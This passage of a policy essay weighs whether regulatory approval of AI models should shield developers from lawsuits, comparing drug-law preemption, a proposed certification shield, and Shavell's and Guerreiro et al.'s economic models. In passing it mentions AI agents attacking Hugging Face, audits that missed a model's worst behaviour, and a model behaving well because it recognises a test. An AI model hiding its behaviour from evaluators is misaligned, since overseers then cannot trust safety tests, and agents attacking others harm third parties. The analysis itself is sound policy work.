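| Brand-name drug | Usually not, if the claim is about warnings | The company can strengthen a warning without waiting |
| Generic drug | Largely | The company must copy the original label |
| Fully reviewed medical device | Largely | Congress barred additional state requirements |
| Childhood vaccine | Largely, but a fund pays victims | Congress feared that manufacturers would stop production |
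| Small aircraft | No, but most suits end after 18 years | Old designs have proved themselves, and endless liability hurt the industry |

### What "like drug makers" would mean for AI

A frontier developer most resembles a brand-name drug company because it designs the product, runs the main tests and is the first to learn about new dangers. If an AI approval law treated developers the way drug law treats brand-name companies, approval would not stop most lawsuits over inadequate warnings.

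Warnings matter less for AI, however, because families suing over chatbots mostly complain about the design. Drug companies can't change an approved molecule without the FDA's permission, so some federal courts have barred design claims even against brand-name manufacturers. Copying drug law word for word could protect AI developers in the cases that supporters of liability care about.

Whether approval blocks lawsuits would probably depend on the rules for updating approved models. Suppose a developer learns in May that its approved model helps people stalk their former partners, and could fix this within a day. If the law lets it tighten the safeguards first and tell the regulator later, it has no excuse for waiting, and a victim attacked in June can sue over the delay. If the law forbids any change without approval, the developer can argue that federal law made the fix impossible, as the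 generic manufacturers did. The faster process for urgent safety fixes proposed in *Certified Safe* would therefore protect victims' right to sue as well as users' safety.

A tutoring company that builds its app on an approved model might be in the same position as a generic drug maker. If the approval required the company to use the developer's safeguards unchanged, the company could argue that it had no lawful way to improve them. The parents of an injured child would then need to be able to sue the developer.

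Congress could avoid much of this litigation by stating that approval does not bar lawsuits, but it would have to word the law carefully. In 2000 the Supreme Court blocked a suit over a car without a driver's airbag, even though the safety law said that meeting federal standards did not exempt carmakers from ordinary liability. Regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety devices, and the majority thought a verdict requiring airbags would defeat that policy. An AI law should therefore say that the regulator's tests are minimum requirements and that juries may hold developers to a higher standard.

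### Protection in exchange for certification

Ball, who opposes a licensing regime, wants to offer developers legal protection in exchange for accepting voluntary oversight. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers once a year. A developer that joined and met the standards could not be sued under tort law for harm others caused by misusing its model.

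Under Ball's proposal, a developer would lose its protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and it would still have to obey consumer-protection and civil rights laws. It would also remain liable for its own use of a model, so the shield would not cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face. If the commission found that a private body had been negligent, it could revoke that body's licence, and every developer the body had certified would lose its protection. Ball hopes this would discourage companies from choosing the most lenient auditor.

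The main argument for the shield is that AI is becoming a basic technology, like electricity or the telephone, and nobody can sue a phone company because a fraudster made calls on its network. Ball also expects victims to sue whichever company has the most money, even if another was more to blame. For example, a Chinese start-up built the AI agent Manus using models from Alibaba and Anthropic, and an American harmed by Manus would find Anthropic by far the easiest of the three to sue.

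The telephone comparison leaves out the developer's control over how its model is used. A phone company carries whatever its customers say, whereas a developer trains its model to refuse some requests, watches for suspicious accounts and can block them. Suppose a hacker with no savings uses a certified model to rob a clinic, and the developer had carelessly left out a cheap safeguard. Under Ball's scheme the clinic would bear the loss, though it had never agreed to give up its right to sue and could have done less than the developer to prevent the attack.

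The scheme also works only if developers value the shield. Few companies would accept audits to avoid liability for misuse if courts would rarely impose it anyway. More developers would join if courts would often hold them liable, but then many victims would lose claims they would otherwise have won. Certification would have to prevent enough harm to make up for that.

Ball suggests softer versions of the shield. The full shield could apply only below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that threshold, or alternatively for all claims, a court would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, and the victim could try to prove otherwise. Ball accepts that some developers might then decline to join.

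### Compliance as evidence

Under the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill, compliance with a regulation or an industry standard "does not by itself defeat liability", and neither does following the state of the art. But a developer could still use a good testing record in its defence.

This resembles the rule at Levine's trial. The judge told jurors they could consider Wyeth's compliance with FDA requirements, but that compliance did not prove the warnings were adequate. Michigan gave drug makers much stronger protection from 1996, barring nearly all suits over FDA-approved drugs unless the manufacturer had deceived or bribed the agency. The state repealed that rule in 2023.

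Treating approval as evidence lets a jury consider what the regulator examined. A developer whose model passed tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons would get little help from them in a suit over a teenager's suicide. But it would have a strong defence if the victim's lawyers argued that it should have used a safeguard that the regulator had studied and rejected as dangerous. Outcomes would be uncertain, though, because two juries could give the same approval different weight. Under strict liability, approval would make no difference.

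### Why combine rules and lawsuits?

The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard theory in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works better when companies know more about their risks than the government does, and it is cheaper to run because courts get involved only after somebody is hurt. Regulation works better when a company couldn't pay for the harm, or when victims are unlikely to sue because they can't tell who hurt them. Many activities raise problems for both approaches, so Shavell favoured using them together.

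A companion paper from the same year puts this into a mathematical model. A company spends *x* on care, which reduces the probability *p(x)* of an accident that would do harm *h*. Society wants to minimise the total cost, *x + p(x)h*. A company that faces only lawsuits minimises

*x + q × p(x) × (h or the company's assets, whichever is smaller)*,

where *q* is the chance that victims sue successfully. Companies know their own *h*, but the regulator knows only how *h* varies across the industry, so it has to set one standard for everybody.

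Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accident at a low-risk company would cost $300 million and one at a high-risk company would cost $1.2 billion. Without safety testing, each company has a 10% chance of an accident. Basic testing costs $10 million and cuts the chance to 5%, while thorough testing costs $30 million and cuts it to 2%. Both companies can pay for the harm, but victims win in court only 60% of the time.

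| Rule | Low-risk company | High-risk company | Total cost, including expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits only | No testing | Thorough testing | $84 million |
| Basic testing required, no lawsuits | Basic testing | Basic testing | $95 million |
| Thorough testing required, no lawsuits | Thorough testing | Thorough testing | $90 million |
| Basic testing required, with lawsuits | Basic testing | Thorough testing | $79 million |

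With lawsuits alone, the low-risk company skips testing because its expected liability is $18 million, while basic testing plus the remaining liability would cost $19 million. Requiring basic testing closes this gap, and the threat of lawsuits still makes the high-risk company do more than the minimum. If passing the basic test protected both companies from lawsuits, the high-risk company would stop there, and the total cost would rise from $79 million to $95 million. The regulator could respond by requiring thorough testing from everyone, but that would waste money at the low-risk company.

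This is the best theoretical argument against a shield, but it depends on the company having enough money. If the high-risk company had only $300 million, basic testing would be cheaper for it even with lawsuits, so liability wouldn't lead it to test beyond the required minimum. For a catastrophe that would bankrupt any developer, the regulator has to set the standard as if lawsuits didn't exist.

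Two of Shavell's other assumptions fit frontier AI badly. He assumes companies know how much harm they could do, but OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its own model, and Anthropic's audits missed the worst of Mythos 5's behaviour. He also assumes the regulator knows the range of risks across the industry, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate it. A third difference favours regulation. Shavell assumes the regulator can't examine each company separately, but an AI regulator with half a dozen frontier developers could assess each one and require more of those that pose greater risks.

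### Testing on a small group first

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) applies similar reasoning to an AI developer that can try an algorithm on a small group before releasing it to everyone. The developer first decides how far to go beyond existing technology. An algorithm that goes further is more useful, but its side effects on other people are less certain. After the trial, the developer can release the algorithm widely or withdraw it.

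With no regulation or liability, a developer considers only the harm it would suffer as a member of the public. It therefore releases some algorithms that do more harm than good, and skips the trial for some moderately risky ones that society would want to test first. If everyone agrees about the risks, making the developer pay for all the harm to others solves the problem completely.

Limited liability can make it profitable to sell an algorithm that does more harm than good. Guerreiro and colleagues model this by capping the developer's payments at its revenue. Suppose each copy of an algorithm is worth $50 to its buyer and has a 10% chance of doing $1,000 of damage to other people. The expected damage is $100, so a fully liable developer wouldn't sell it. With the cap, the developer expects to pay only $5 (10% of $50) and keep $45, so it will sell the algorithm and has little reason to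 run a trial that might stop the sale.

Charging the developer $100 per copy in advance would stop the sale even with the cap. But somebody has to estimate the 10% probability, and developers may honestly believe it is 1%. At 1%, a developer would expect to pay only $10 per copy and would sell the algorithm even under full liability. A tax could in theory correct for the difference in beliefs, but it would give developers a reason to lie about what they believe.

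Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that a regulator require trials and approve each release, which they compare with drug regulation. In the example, a trial that showed whether the algorithm was harmful would let society keep it in the 90% of cases where it was safe.

Several assumptions behind that recommendation fail for frontier AI:

- The model has one developer, so nobody loses customers to a rival during the trial.
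- The developer can withdraw the algorithm after the trial and end its effects, which is impossible with open weights or an engineered virus.
- Even a tiny trial always provides useful information. An appendix allows for trials that fail, but not for a model that behaves well because it recognises the test.
- Harm grows with the number of users, so a small trial is a safe one. A single malicious user could do enormous damage, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no outside users at all.

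In the model, approval also doesn't fix the developer's choice of which algorithm to build. Under fairly general conditions, the developer chooses one that is too risky because it doesn't pay for the harm to others, even when the regulator makes the right decision about each finished algorithm. The regulator could threaten to reject algorithms that are too risky, but the threat isn't credible. Once the developer has paid to build a useful algorithm and it has done well in its trial, rejecting it would make society worse off.

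Guerreiro and colleagues don't examine approval and liability together. But the remaining problem comes from harm the developer doesn't pay for, so making it pay for even part of that harm should lead it to choose safer projects. A shield for approved models would remove that pressure when the regulator has the least influence, before there is a model to test.
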